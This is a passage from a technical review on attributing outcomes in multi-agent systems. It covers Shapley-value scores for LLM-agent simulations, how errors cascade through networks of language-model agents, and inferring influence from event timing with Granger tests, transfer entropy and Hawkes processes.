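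But holding the actions fixed also limits what the scores mean. Suppose one trader's sale lowers the price, and a second trader panics and sells too. When the software replaces the first sale with a hold, the second trader still sells. The first sale therefore gets no credit for causing the second, which counts as independent. In the terms of the sepsis study, the scores include effects through the environment but not through other agents' responses.

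To check the sampling, Tang and colleagues ran a small version with four agents and five steps. Its 20 actions form about a million coalitions, few enough to compute exact values. They compared the estimated and exact scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are proportional. With 1,000 samples, the average similarity was at least 0.991 for all five language models in both the economy and the market. With ten samples, it was as low as 0.663. The full simulations had at least 13 times as many actions, so their accuracy is less certain. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest scores, so a high value doesn't mean the small scores are in the right order.

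### When the risk arose and who contributed

Adding up the scores for each step shows when the risk arose. Tang and colleagues found the first step at which the running total exceeded 90% of the threshold, then measured how much of the run was left before the event. The table gives the range of averages for the five models.

| Simulation | Part of the run still to come |
|---|---|
| Economy | 46% to 79% |
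| Market | 3% to 22% |
| Social network | 0% to 2% |

Most of the risk in the economy came from decisions made long before the event, while in the market and the network it usually came from actions just before. The economy and the market have the same risk formula, so the formula alone can't explain the difference between them. One weakness of the timing measure is that the running total can pass 90% early and then fall back, because some later actions reduce the risk. Each average also covers only five runs, and the results for the economy varied widely from run to run.

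Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent contributes everything. Its averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. If five of ten agents contributed equally and the other five nothing, the coefficient would be 0.5, so these values don't indicate that a small subset is responsible. The evidence is stronger for kinds of behavior, such as trading a particular index, where the averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.75.

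The researchers then tested the scores by replacing the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones. In 14 of the 15 combinations of simulation and model, this reduced the risk more than replacing the top ten actions chosen by any of four other methods, including leave-one-out. In the market, the risk fell by 51% to 78%. But in the economy with Qwen-Plus, it fell by only 1%, and replacing only the top three actions raised it by 32%. This can happen because a Shapley value averages an action's effect over many coalitions, while the test replaces a few actions and keeps the rest.

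### How much depends on the safe actions

The safe action is to work and consume at a fixed rate of 80% in the economy, to hold in the market, and to do nothing in the network. The scores therefore measure the effects of departing from steady participation in the economy, and of acting at all in the market and network. An agent in the economy that always works and consumes at 80% scores zero, even if other agents' behavior makes that level of spending harmful.

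A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the risk is the square of the change in total spending. A spent $100 both last month and this month, while B's spending rose from $60 to $70. The total therefore rose by $10, and the risk is 100.

| Safe action | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $80 | 200 | −100 |
| Spend the same as last month | 0 | 100 |

With the first safe action, A caused the risk and B reduced it. With the second, B caused all of it. If both agents take the safe action, total spending stays at $160 under either definition, so the simulation results are no reason to call one choice safer than the other.

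Tang and colleagues did not test alternative safe actions, so it is unclear how many of their findings would hold with a different one. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), a later study from the same laboratory, also uses EconAgent, but its safe action is to do no work, consume nothing and invest nothing. Researchers can evidently disagree about which action is neutral. The later study also changed the risk measure, so comparing the two sets of results can't isolate the effect of the safe action. A direct test would repeat the attribution with several plausible safe actions and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

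### Dividing a formula among a million accounts

In an ordinary Shapley calculation, a player is either present or absent. The Aumann–Shapley method, published in 1974, instead brings in all the players gradually and together. Their features, such as how often they post, rise in step from a baseline to their actual values. Along the way, each player gets credit for the change due to its own rise. If f is the outcome and τ goes from 0 (baseline) to 1 (actual values), a player with one feature z and a baseline of zero gets

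z × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂z, with every feature at τ times its actual value) dτ

Suppose the outcome is x times y, with x = 2 and y = 3. At point τ, the slope of the outcome with respect to x is 3τ, which averages 1.5 along the path. The first player gets 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the second gets the other 3. The method needs only the slopes of f, so nothing has to be rerun. For a million accounts, the calculation took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values. However, it requires a formula, or a model that stands in for one.

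The data came from real accounts on the social network Bluesky, not from LLM agents. The researchers captured its public feed from 7 to 20 April 2026 and kept 1,671,587 active users. They gave each account three features: the logarithms of its number of followers, its posts on a topic and the replies it received on that topic. Their main measure of how much attention a topic got, which they call heat, is

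heat = log(1 + average followers score × average posts score × average replies score)

For this formula, the integral gives each account a share of the heat equal to the average of its shares of the three totals. The table shows the results for Mythos, a technology topic. The small panels show averages over ten draws.

| Accounts | All 1,671,587 | Biased panel of 100 | Random panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
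| Top 1% by followers | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% | 9.7% |
| Other 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 89.5% |

The biased panels came from the most visible 5% of accounts, judged by followers and activity on the topic. The researchers chose this method because they think small studies often pick their agents in a similar way. In these panels, the upper two tiers had 48% of the heat, compared with 24% at full scale.

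The biased panels very likely overstated the role of popular accounts, since about 20 of their 100 members belonged to the top 1%. The large share of the bottom 90% also depends on the logarithms, which give an account with a million followers only twice the followers score of an account with a thousand. Raw follower counts would presumably give the top accounts a far larger share.

The baseline matters here too. The researchers tried three baselines on samples of 10,000 accounts. Using zero or the average account as the baseline gave almost identical rankings. Using each account's first-day features left the top ten nearly unchanged, but the overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with the ranking from the zero baseline.

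### When rescaling can correct a small sample

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* includes a theorem on when wrong shares from a small panel can be corrected by multiplying them all by the same number. This always works if the measure is an average of separate scores, one per account. Each account's share is then its own score divided by the total. Moving from the panel to the full population changes only the total, so every share changes by the same factor.

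If the formula includes interactions between accounts, there may be no single factor that corrects every share. Suppose three accounts have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the measure adds up the products of all pairs. The products are 1, 2 and 2, and the method divides each equally between its pair, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A panel of only the first and third accounts has a single product, so each gets 50%. To correct these shares, the first account's must be multiplied by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8.

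The theorem doesn't show that rescaling fails for every measure with interactions, and the researchers leave that question open. Even when rescaling works, it corrects only the shares of the accounts in the panel. For a simple average of the three features, the top 1% had 22.5% of the total in the biased panels and 2.1% at full scale. No multiplier can correct this difference, because most of the other accounts are missing from the panels.

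The researchers conclude that measures with interactions require attribution at full scale, which seems too strong given their own results. Random samples of 100,000 accounts gave the three tiers 3.9%, 19.5% and 76.6% of the heat, all within half a percentage point of the full-scale shares. Biased samples of the same size still gave the top 1% about 10% of the heat. The researchers say most of the shift in their main comparison came from how they drew the panel, not from the form of the measure.

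None of these shares shows what would have happened without an account. When the researchers write that an agent "drove" something, they mean that it has a large share of the measure, and they explicitly say they are not claiming counterfactual causation. An account with many followers gets credit for those followers even if it never mentioned the topic. The formula also can't adjust for posts that other people would not have written if that account had been silent.

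### Shares from a single trace

Jiang and colleagues' Semantic Cooperative Games framework divides credit among the LLM agents in a team without rerunning them. It starts from the items in a scoring guide and works backward through the trace. A language model classifies each relevant statement as new, carried over from earlier text or derived from it, and the framework assigns each support link to the agent that made the step. Together, the links give a rule for which agents were enough to produce each scored item.

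In the medical example, A extracts a patient's details and symptoms from the record. B uses these to diagnose a heart attack and to reduce a drug dose because of the patient's low weight. C makes the same diagnosis directly from the record. D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

The rule for the diagnosis is (A AND B) OR C, which as a sum is

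a·b + c − a·b·c

Dividing each term equally among its agents gives C two-thirds of the 10 points, and A and B one-sixth each. The prescription needs the diagnosis, the reduced dose and D. The reduced dose already requires A and B, who can also supply the diagnosis. C is therefore unnecessary, and the rule simplifies to A AND B AND D.

| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
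| Prescription | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Total | 8.33 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Jiang and colleagues call these totals Semantic Shapley Values. They equal ordinary Shapley values if the rules are right and an agent's contribution doesn't depend on the order of messages or on who else takes part.

In the medical test, the three agents form seven coalitions with at least one member. The method evaluates only one of these, so it makes 85.7% fewer model calls than the exact calculation. With four agents, the reduction rose to 93.3%, but the rank correlation with the exact values fell from 0.814 to 0.665.

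Some errors came from how the model read the scoring guide. One item required the answer to say that a patient's ulcers might indicate leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Both A and B named the disease, but the model gave credit only to A because B had stated it as a definite diagnosis. Another item deducted points for not clearly opposing an unproven treatment. All three agents had failed to oppose it, but the model blamed only the one that had mentioned it with reservations.

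Jiang and colleagues also checked 160 links by removing the supporting statements and rerunning the agent that had used them. In 149 cases (93%), the derived statement mostly disappeared, as expected if the link was real. This is good evidence for the links the model found, but the test can't detect links the model missed. When the researchers used other models to draw the graphs, the links sometimes had almost no overlap with the original ones, but the agents' rankings still had correlations above 0.81. A developer should therefore trust the ranking more than any particular link.

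### Contribution and the damage an agent can do

An agent that contributes little can still do great damage when it fails, so Jiang and colleagues tested how closely agents' Shapley shares match the damage their errors cause. On four kinds of task, they inserted false content into each agent's work and measured how much the team's score dropped. The average rank correlation between the agents' shares and these drops was 0.87 with moderate or severe errors and 0.61 with mild ones. The researchers had designed the teams so that later agents could not easily reconstruct missing information, which probably raised the correlations.

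An agent's share and the damage from corrupting it diverged in another team, where several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent had a very low share because it added almost no content, but corrupting it sharply reduced the score because everything passed through it. In a chain of five agents, corrupting almost any one of them did serious damage, whatever its share.

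Removing an agent can also give different results from corrupting it. On the medical safety task, the agent that recommended the next step had 22% of the contribution but accounted for 78% of the total drop when the researchers removed agents one at a time. Semantic Shapley Values may therefore help show which agent supplied the content of an answer, but a developer deciding which agent needs the most checking should test failures directly.

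### What the three kinds of share measure

| Work | Player | What gets rerun | Question the number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | One action at one step | The simulation, with every action fixed | How much risk did this action add, compared with a safe one? |
| *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* | One account or agent | Nothing | How much of a formula's value comes from this account's features? |
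| Jiang and colleagues | One agent in a team | Nothing | How much of the scored content did this agent help to produce? |

In all three cases, the calculation leaves out how the other agents would have responded to a change. In a market where traders react to one another, those responses may be the main reason for a crash. Including such responses in the simulated economy would require the language models to make tens of millions of new decisions to explain one event, since there are 340,000 reruns with hundreds of decisions in each.

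An investigator could use less computation by testing only the ten actions with the highest existing scores. The investigator would replace each action in turn and rerun the economy 100 times from that point, with the agents free to respond. This would take at most about 340,000 decisions, plus up to 34,000 for every 100 reruns without a change. It could miss an action that mattered only because of how others reacted, such as the sale that started the panic.

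## How errors and behavior spread through a network of agents

When a sale starts a panic, most of the damage comes from traders reacting to the sale. Such reactions can form a cascade, in which each affected agent can affect others. Network models explain cascades in terms of which agents can reach which others and how likely each agent is to adopt what reaches it.

### Turning a system into a graph

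A graph consists of nodes and links. For the bridge report, the simplest graph has a node for each agent and two links, from A to C and from B to C. An error by A can reach C along these links, but an error by C can't reach A. Nodes can also be shared files, such as the empty one in the AI Village case.

Links in a graph of agent interactions can point opposite to the direction of influence. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) built a graph of Moltbook, a social platform where only AI agents can post, linking 90,704 agents through their replies and mentions. A reply link points from the replier to the post's author, but the reply shows that the post reached the replier, so any influence probably ran from the author to the replier.

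Yee and Koh also weighted each link by the number of interactions. Agents that interact often may still have little influence on each other, since one wrong plan can affect an agent more than a hundred status reports do.

Timing can rule out some paths. Suppose B writes to C at noon and A writes to B at one o'clock. A graph that omits these times has a path from A through B to C, but A's message cannot have affected what C read at noon.

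A link between two agents, even a correctly dated one, may show only that one had access to the other's output, not that it used it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, draw a link whenever one agent's output enters another's context. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that direct interactions on Moltbook did not make agents' posts more alike. But *MoltNet* (2026) found that early hostile posts in a thread increased conflict in later replies. The same links may therefore spread one kind of behavior but not another. The next section covers links that nobody recorded.

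### What degree and centrality can explain

An agent's degree is the number of links it has. In a directed graph, its out-degree is the number of links that leave it, and its in-degree is the number that arrive. Centrality is a broader family of measures of an agent's position in the network.

| Measure | What it computes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | How many agents this one is in direct contact with | Whether they adopt anything, and whom they reach next |
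| Betweenness | How often the agent lies on the shortest path between two others | Whether messages take the shortest path |
| PageRank | A score that is higher when links come from agents with high scores themselves | Whether a link carries influence at all |

An agent's position in the network can strongly affect how far its errors spread. Xie and colleagues planted an error in teams where a coordinator passes messages between workers. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks they tested when the error started with the coordinator, but only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other when it started with a worker. The coordinator's high betweenness helps explain this difference, because a worker's error can reach the other workers only if the coordinator passes it on.

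Agents with many contacts don't always learn to coordinate much sooner than agents with few. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game with up to 100,000 agents, using response probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. In one network, the best-connected group of agents averaged about 55 contacts and the least-connected group about four, so the best-connected group played 12.6 times as many games. If only an agent's own experience mattered, that group would reach a given success rate 12.6 times sooner. With GPT-4o's responses, it was at most about 1.8 times sooner, because an agent's success is limited by that of its partners, most of which have few contacts.

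The overall structure of a network can also change the outcome when every agent has the same number of contacts. In most cases, the same word won on every network. But with GPT-4o's responses and 100,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every run where any two agents could meet, and "he" won every run where each agent had four fixed contacts. Within each population, every agent had the same number of contacts, so differences in connectedness between agents can't explain the reversal.

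### Branching processes

A graph sets out where an error can go, and a spreading model adds how likely it is to get there. The simplest is a branching process. Suppose four agents read a wrong message, each adopts the error with probability 0.2, and each adopter's own message has four new readers. Every affected agent then affects 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others on average. This average is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. Counting the first agent, the expected total is

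1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

Small changes in the adoption probability matter most when the reproduction number is near 1. An increase from 0.2 to 0.24 raises the expected total from 5 to 25. At a probability of 0.3, the reproduction number is 1.2 and the cascade can grow without limit in the model. About 60% of such cascades still die out by chance, so an investigator who sees one error disappear can't conclude that the next one will.

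The average number of contacts per agent can badly understate the risk of spread. Suppose that 90 agents have two contacts each and ten agents have 20. The average is 3.8, which at an adoption probability of 0.2 would give a reproduction number of about 0.8. But errors travel along links, so they are more likely to reach an agent that has many links. If the links are otherwise random, an agent reached along a link has 10.5 further contacts on average, and the reproduction number is about 2.1.

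The assumption that an error will keep reaching new agents soon fails in small teams. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the reproduction number as a metric for groups of six agents, where an error that reaches everyone in the first round cannot spread further.

Xie and colleagues derive a condition for early growth that takes account of the links and of agents dropping an error:

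βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the probability that an agent adopts an error after reading it, and δ is the probability that an affected agent drops it in a given round. A is the table of links, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly messages feed back through the graph. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a coordinator with four workers.

For a one-way chain it is 0, because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the condition never holds. Yet when Xie and colleagues sent a meaningless codeword down a chain of five agents, an average of 92% of the agents ended up repeating it. The condition detects self-sustaining growth, but a short chain can fail without such growth.

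### Thresholds and financial defaults

In the branching process, each message gives its reader a separate chance to adopt, so having many contacts makes an agent easier to affect. In a common kind of threshold model, an agent adopts once a large enough share of its contacts has done so, and having many contacts can make it harder to affect. With a threshold of 20%, for example, an agent with 4 contacts adopts after one of them does, while an agent with 20 contacts adopts only after four do.

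Yee and Koh looked for such patterns on Moltbook and identified 10,323 cascades by finding phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. One analysis found that the chance of adoption rose with repeated exposure, but by less each time. In another, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Both could be true if the most receptive agents adopt early, so that the agents who have yet to adopt are more resistant. But agents can use the same phrase by coincidence, so this is weak evidence about how anything spread.

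Financial models measure a similar threshold in money. In Eisenberg and Noe's 2001 model, a bank that can't pay its debts in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. The model finds payments that are consistent across all the banks. Suppose bank X owes Y $100, while Y owes Z $80 and has $30 of other assets. If X pays $60, Y has $90 and can still pay Z, but if X pays only $40, Y has $70 and defaults too. DebtRank, which Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, also counts losses that stop short of default. Each bank passes on distress in proportion to the share of its capital it has lost, and does so only once, so the same loss isn't counted repeatedly when debts form a loop. Both models can use recorded debts instead of guessed adoption probabilities, but their basic versions leave out panic selling.

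### Errors in teams of language models

Xie and colleagues tested how an accidental error spreads in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. To start every run the same way, they planted the error in the first agent's instructions. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. The team's structure affected the timing. The error moved down chains one agent at a time, spread to all the workers once a coordinator adopted it, and spread through group chats within three steps. It reached every agent in some teams that included a reviewer.

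These results may overstate how far ordinary mistakes spread. Agents tend to trust their instructions, and a reviewer may have been unable to tell that the notice was outdated. The teams also had only three or four members, so reaching "every agent" meant reaching two or three agents besides the first.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that models made on their own. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. A hallucination score from 0 to 1 measured how poorly the known facts supported an answer. From the first agent to the last, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three.

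The researchers also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Error preserved | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
| Correct claim damaged or removed | 3.8% |
| Otherwise transformed | 1.6% |

About 48% of the claims carried some error forward, counting the weakened ones. If one agent reads each message, that gives a reproduction number of roughly 0.5. If four agents read each message and behaved the same way, it would be about 1.9. The corrections also did some harm. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted or damaged correct claims.

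Correction explains only part of the falling score. The averages for each model and each position imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. When the researchers varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with an average of 0.418 when it went first, so reading earlier answers seems to help. But chains that ended with Llama 3 scored 0.263 and 0.271, so which model goes last also matters.

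The two studies are less contradictory than they look. A model's training may cover photosynthesis well enough for it to correct another agent, but it doesn't cover where a particular company keeps its data.

### Measuring responses in context

If adoption depends on the claim and the reader, a graph alone isn't enough to predict a cascade. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this with four political posts. They told a small language model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed supported a post and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of supporters.

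Whether the model shared a post depended on both how many contacts it had and how many of them had shared the post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A fixed number of contacts doesn't predict sharing either, because sharing became more likely than not at about six or seven contacts out of 20, but at 12 to 18 out of 152.

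A post's content affected sharing most when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the model shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post could spread from 1.6% of the agents to 73%, while the other three posts showed no such jump.

To predict a cascade, Baumann and Starnini combined the responses with a theory of spreading on networks. An agent that declines gets asked again whenever another contact shares. If f(m) is the probability of sharing when m contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has shared by then is

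1 − [1 − f(1)] × [1 − f(2)] × … × [1 − f(m)]

With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 at the first two exposures, for example, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

These predictions closely matched full simulations with 1,000 language-model agents, including the share of initial sharers needed for a post to take off. Predictions from a single response curve, averaged over all numbers of contacts, were much less accurate. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, they predicted that posts would take off from almost no initial sharers, whereas the measured responses required 4% to 13%. This happened because agents with ten or more contacts made up only 11% of that network but had 94% of the weight in the average. On the sparse network, the same averaging failed to predict the gun-rights cascade. Because the error can go in either direction, no correction based on the network alone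 can fix it.

The match with the full simulations is unsurprising because the agents had no memory and received only the post and two numbers. Agents with memories or different personalities would need more measurements, and even this simple case took about two million queries per post. The study also used only one model and one prompt.

Other models may respond very differently. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had one model classify a text, then showed it another model's opposite answer and explanation. They scored the resulting shift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). On a sarcasm-detection test, Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.89, although it had been almost perfectly consistent alone. GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.28.

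Across all the tests, the shift depended more on the model receiving the message than on the one sending it. In 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the receiver became more confident in its original answer. A spreading model that uses the same adoption probability for every link leaves out both effects.

### Changing links, rewritten messages and corrections

Most of these models also keep the links fixed, while real agents may change partners during a run. Passaro and colleagues found that fixed links can affect whether agents reach consensus. Using Llama 3.1's responses, they found two pairs of words that never led to consensus when any agent could meet any other. For one of the pairs, sparse networks with fixed links did produce consensus, because agents met the same neighbors repeatedly and their memories became related. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every game,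 the memories were no longer related, even though each agent kept the same number of contacts. The number of contacts each agent has therefore can't explain the consensus on its own.

In most spreading models, an agent either copies a message or ignores it, but language models rewrite what they read. If A writes "possibly 1932, not confirmed" and C shortens this to "1932", a guess has become a fact without any agent passing on a false statement. Agents can also drop information. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, found that when a search returned a single result, a research agent mentioned it in its next turn only 57% of the time. Some of the unmentioned results may have been useless, so the remaining 43% may overstate how much useful information was lost.

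He also estimates that agents misunderstand about one in sixteen assignments from other agents, though the evidence comes largely from one framework. At that rate, a run with ten assignments has about a 47% chance of at least one misunderstanding. Corrections can get lost or garbled like any other message.

Some models of how errors spread allow agents to drop an error, but usually at a constant rate, regardless of what the other agents argue. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 32 agents that exchanged messages about math problems for eight rounds. With all four language models tested, incorrect majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became incorrect. On political statements, which had no correct answer, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. In both cases the direction depended on the content, which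 a graph of the network doesn't include.

El and colleagues then fitted a model in which each agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and on pressure from friendly and unfriendly contacts. On math questions, agents with the right answer had the most influence. For GPT-4o-mini, they tested the fitted model on new networks, including three kinds it had not been fitted to. It predicted opinions one round ahead with a balanced accuracy of 85% to 98%, where always predicting no change would score 50%. When it predicted the whole discussion from the initial opinions, accuracy fell to between 60% and 89%.

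Chance is part of the difficulty, because groups with the same agents, links and question often developed differently when the researchers reran them. The fitted model reproduced the frequency of each kind of outcome much better than it predicted the outcome for a particular group. It is therefore better suited to explaining why a system tends toward consensus than why one discussion ended in a split.

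## Inferring who influenced whom from the timing of actions

To use a spreading model, an investigator must know which agents can reach which others, and outsiders often lack this information. A stock exchange, for example, publishes when prices changed, but not what made each program trade. Reid and colleagues expect agents to interact increasingly across organizational boundaries, beyond the reach of any one organization's controls. An investigator studying those interactions may have only a list of who acted and when. Several methods try to infer influence from such a list by testing whether one agent's actions help predict another's.

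### Predicting one agent from another

The economist Clive Granger proposed the best-known test in 1969. A "Granger-causes" B if A's past actions improve a prediction of B's next action that already uses B's own past. In the simplest version, an investigator fits two equations:

B now = a + b × (B before) + error

B now = a + b × (B before) + c × (A before) + error

The strength of the relationship is then

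ln(error variance without A / error variance with A)

This is 0 if A's past doesn't help. If it reduces the variance from 4 to 3, the strength is ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

The test can miss an influence that is obvious to anyone who knows the agents' rules. While the two Amazon booksellers drove up the price of the fly book, each price rose by the same factor every day, so a seller's own past prices predicted its next price almost perfectly, and the rival's prices added nothing to the prediction. The dependence became visible only when profnath's price suddenly dropped and bordeebook's followed.

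Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, makes the same comparison without assuming that the relationship is a straight line. It measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has 0. If H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y, the transfer entropy from A to B is

H(B now | B's past) − H(B now | B's past and A's past)

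Both methods usually compare agents in pairs, which fails when two agents jointly determine what a third does. Suppose A and B each buy or sell at random every minute, and a minute later C buys if exactly one of them bought (an exclusive-or rule).

| A | B | C, one minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Sells | Sells | Sells |
| Sells | Buys | Buys |
| Buys | Sells | Buys |
| Buys | Buys | Sells |

A and B together determine C's action completely, but the transfer entropy from each of them to C is zero. C is equally likely to buy or sell whatever A does, so knowing A's action leaves the uncertainty about C at 1 bit. The same is true of B.

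The investigator can find the rule by measuring how much A's past helps predict C's next action once B's past is known, which is 1 bit. But with 20 agents, 171 different pairs could jointly influence any one agent. If the last five actions of three agents matter, there are 32,768 possible histories, and a short record will contain few of them. Accounting for B's past can also hide an influence. If A and B always act alike and C copies them, the transfer entropy from either one to C is 1 bit when measured alone, but 0 when the other's past is taken into account.

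### Coordination in groups that cannot communicate

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for joint effects of this kind in groups of language models. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others had guessed or how many agents were in the group. If the total is 10 too low and all ten agents add 10, it ends up 90 too high, so the agents need to react differently from one another.

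One of Riedl's tests measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it. A positive result means the group's total contains information that the separate guesses do not. To rule out chance, Riedl repeated the calculation on data shuffled in two ways. One mixed up which agent had made which guess, and the other shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another.

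Groups with plain instructions showed joint effects over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona led to stable differences between them. When the agents were also prompted to think about what the others might do, their guesses complemented one another in ways that served the goal. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), alignment and complementary information predicted success in these experiments only in combination.

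Because the prompts varied at random, the experiment is good evidence that prompts change coordination. It doesn't identify who influenced whom, and Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. The agents never exchanged messages, so any effect they had on one another went through the shared feedback, and the statistical links between them don't represent communication.

### Events that trigger other events

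Trades and price changes often come in bursts. The Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes described in 1971, models a burst by letting each event temporarily raise the rate of later ones:

rate at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of events from outside, such as reactions to news. The sum covers all earlier events, and the kernel φ describes how the effect of an event at time tᵢ fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. It is the reproduction number of a cascade applied to events instead of agents.

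If n is 0.7, an outside event leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, events including itself, by the same sum as for cascades. Earlier events triggered about 2.3 of these, or 70%. The share of all events that earlier events triggered therefore equals n, provided that n is below 1 and the outside rate is constant, as Filimonov and Sornette (2012) explain in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*. At n = 0.95, the average total rises to 20 events per outside event.

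A fitted model also gives the probability that one event triggered another, which is the earlier event's share of the total rate when the later one occurs. Suppose μ is 0.2 per second, n is 0.7, and an event's effect fades exponentially with a memory time of one second. One second after a lone event, its contribution to the rate is 0.7 × e⁻¹, or about 0.26 per second, which brings the total to 0.46. An event at that moment therefore has a 0.26/0.46, or about 56%, chance of being a response to the first.

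The model can use a separate kernel for each ordered pair of agents to estimate how many of B's actions each action by A triggers. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, stresses that this is influence in Granger's sense, not a causal effect. A single agent can also produce a burst, as when a firm splits a large order into many small ones.

### The dispute over financial markets

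Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index, for 1998 to 2010. They counted each change in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices as an event, and used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and an exponential kernel. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 at the start to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, which they linked to the growth of algorithmic trading. They also proposed n as a warning sign for events like the Flash Crash.

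Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found that n had been close to 1 all along. They used two-month periods and a kernel that fades much more slowly, so an event could still have effects days later. To explain the earlier result, they simulated markets in which n was always 1 and only the fastest reactions sped up over the years. Fitting an exponential kernel to 30-minute windows of the simulated data gave an n below 1 and rising. They agreed that short-term triggering had increased, but thought that much of the triggering in 1998 had been too slow for a 30-minute window to capture.

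Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* with artificial data in which no event triggered any other. Each day's events were independent and arrived at the average rate of the corresponding real day. The true n was 0, but estimates from two-month periods were around 1 for almost the whole 14 years. The difference between busy and quiet days had produced the appearance of triggering.

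A simple estimator, which Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) derive in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, makes the problem easy to see. It counts the events in many windows of equal length and computes

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the count)

If events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and n is 0. Now suppose that no event triggers any other, but half the windows average 10 events and the other half average 40. The overall mean is 25 and the variance is 25 + 15² = 250, so the formula gives n ≈ 0.68.

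The estimate of n also depends on the length of the window. With 30-second windows, Hardiman and Bouchaud reproduced the rise in n. When they halved the window every 18 months to match the market's growing speed, n stayed roughly constant. With longer windows, n approached 1. They caution that the conclusion holds only if markets are Hawkes processes.

Later work has mostly added reasons for doubt. In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) let the outside rate vary and strongly rejected n = 1 in the markets they studied. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) shows that n may not be constant either. In simulations where n was 0.65 except for a short burst at 1.35, fitting a constant n gave a median estimate of 0.96, although the true average over time was 0.79.

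Some apparent triggering comes from how the data is recorded. Lee studied eight US stocks, most of which nearly always had a one-cent gap between the best buying and selling prices. In such stocks, about half of the newly recorded best national quotes last less than a millisecond, often because updates from different exchanges reach the central feed at different times. One price move can then appear as two events. Fits to the raw data gave about three times as much triggering within one second as fits that counted only prices lasting at least a millisecond. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this error doesn't affect the original estimates.

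More data may not settle the dispute. Herrera-Marín (2026) proves in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* that no estimator can easily distinguish very slow triggering from outside events. If triggering fades as slowly as Hardiman and colleagues estimated for long delays, halving the worst-case error takes about 19 times as much data, instead of the usual four.

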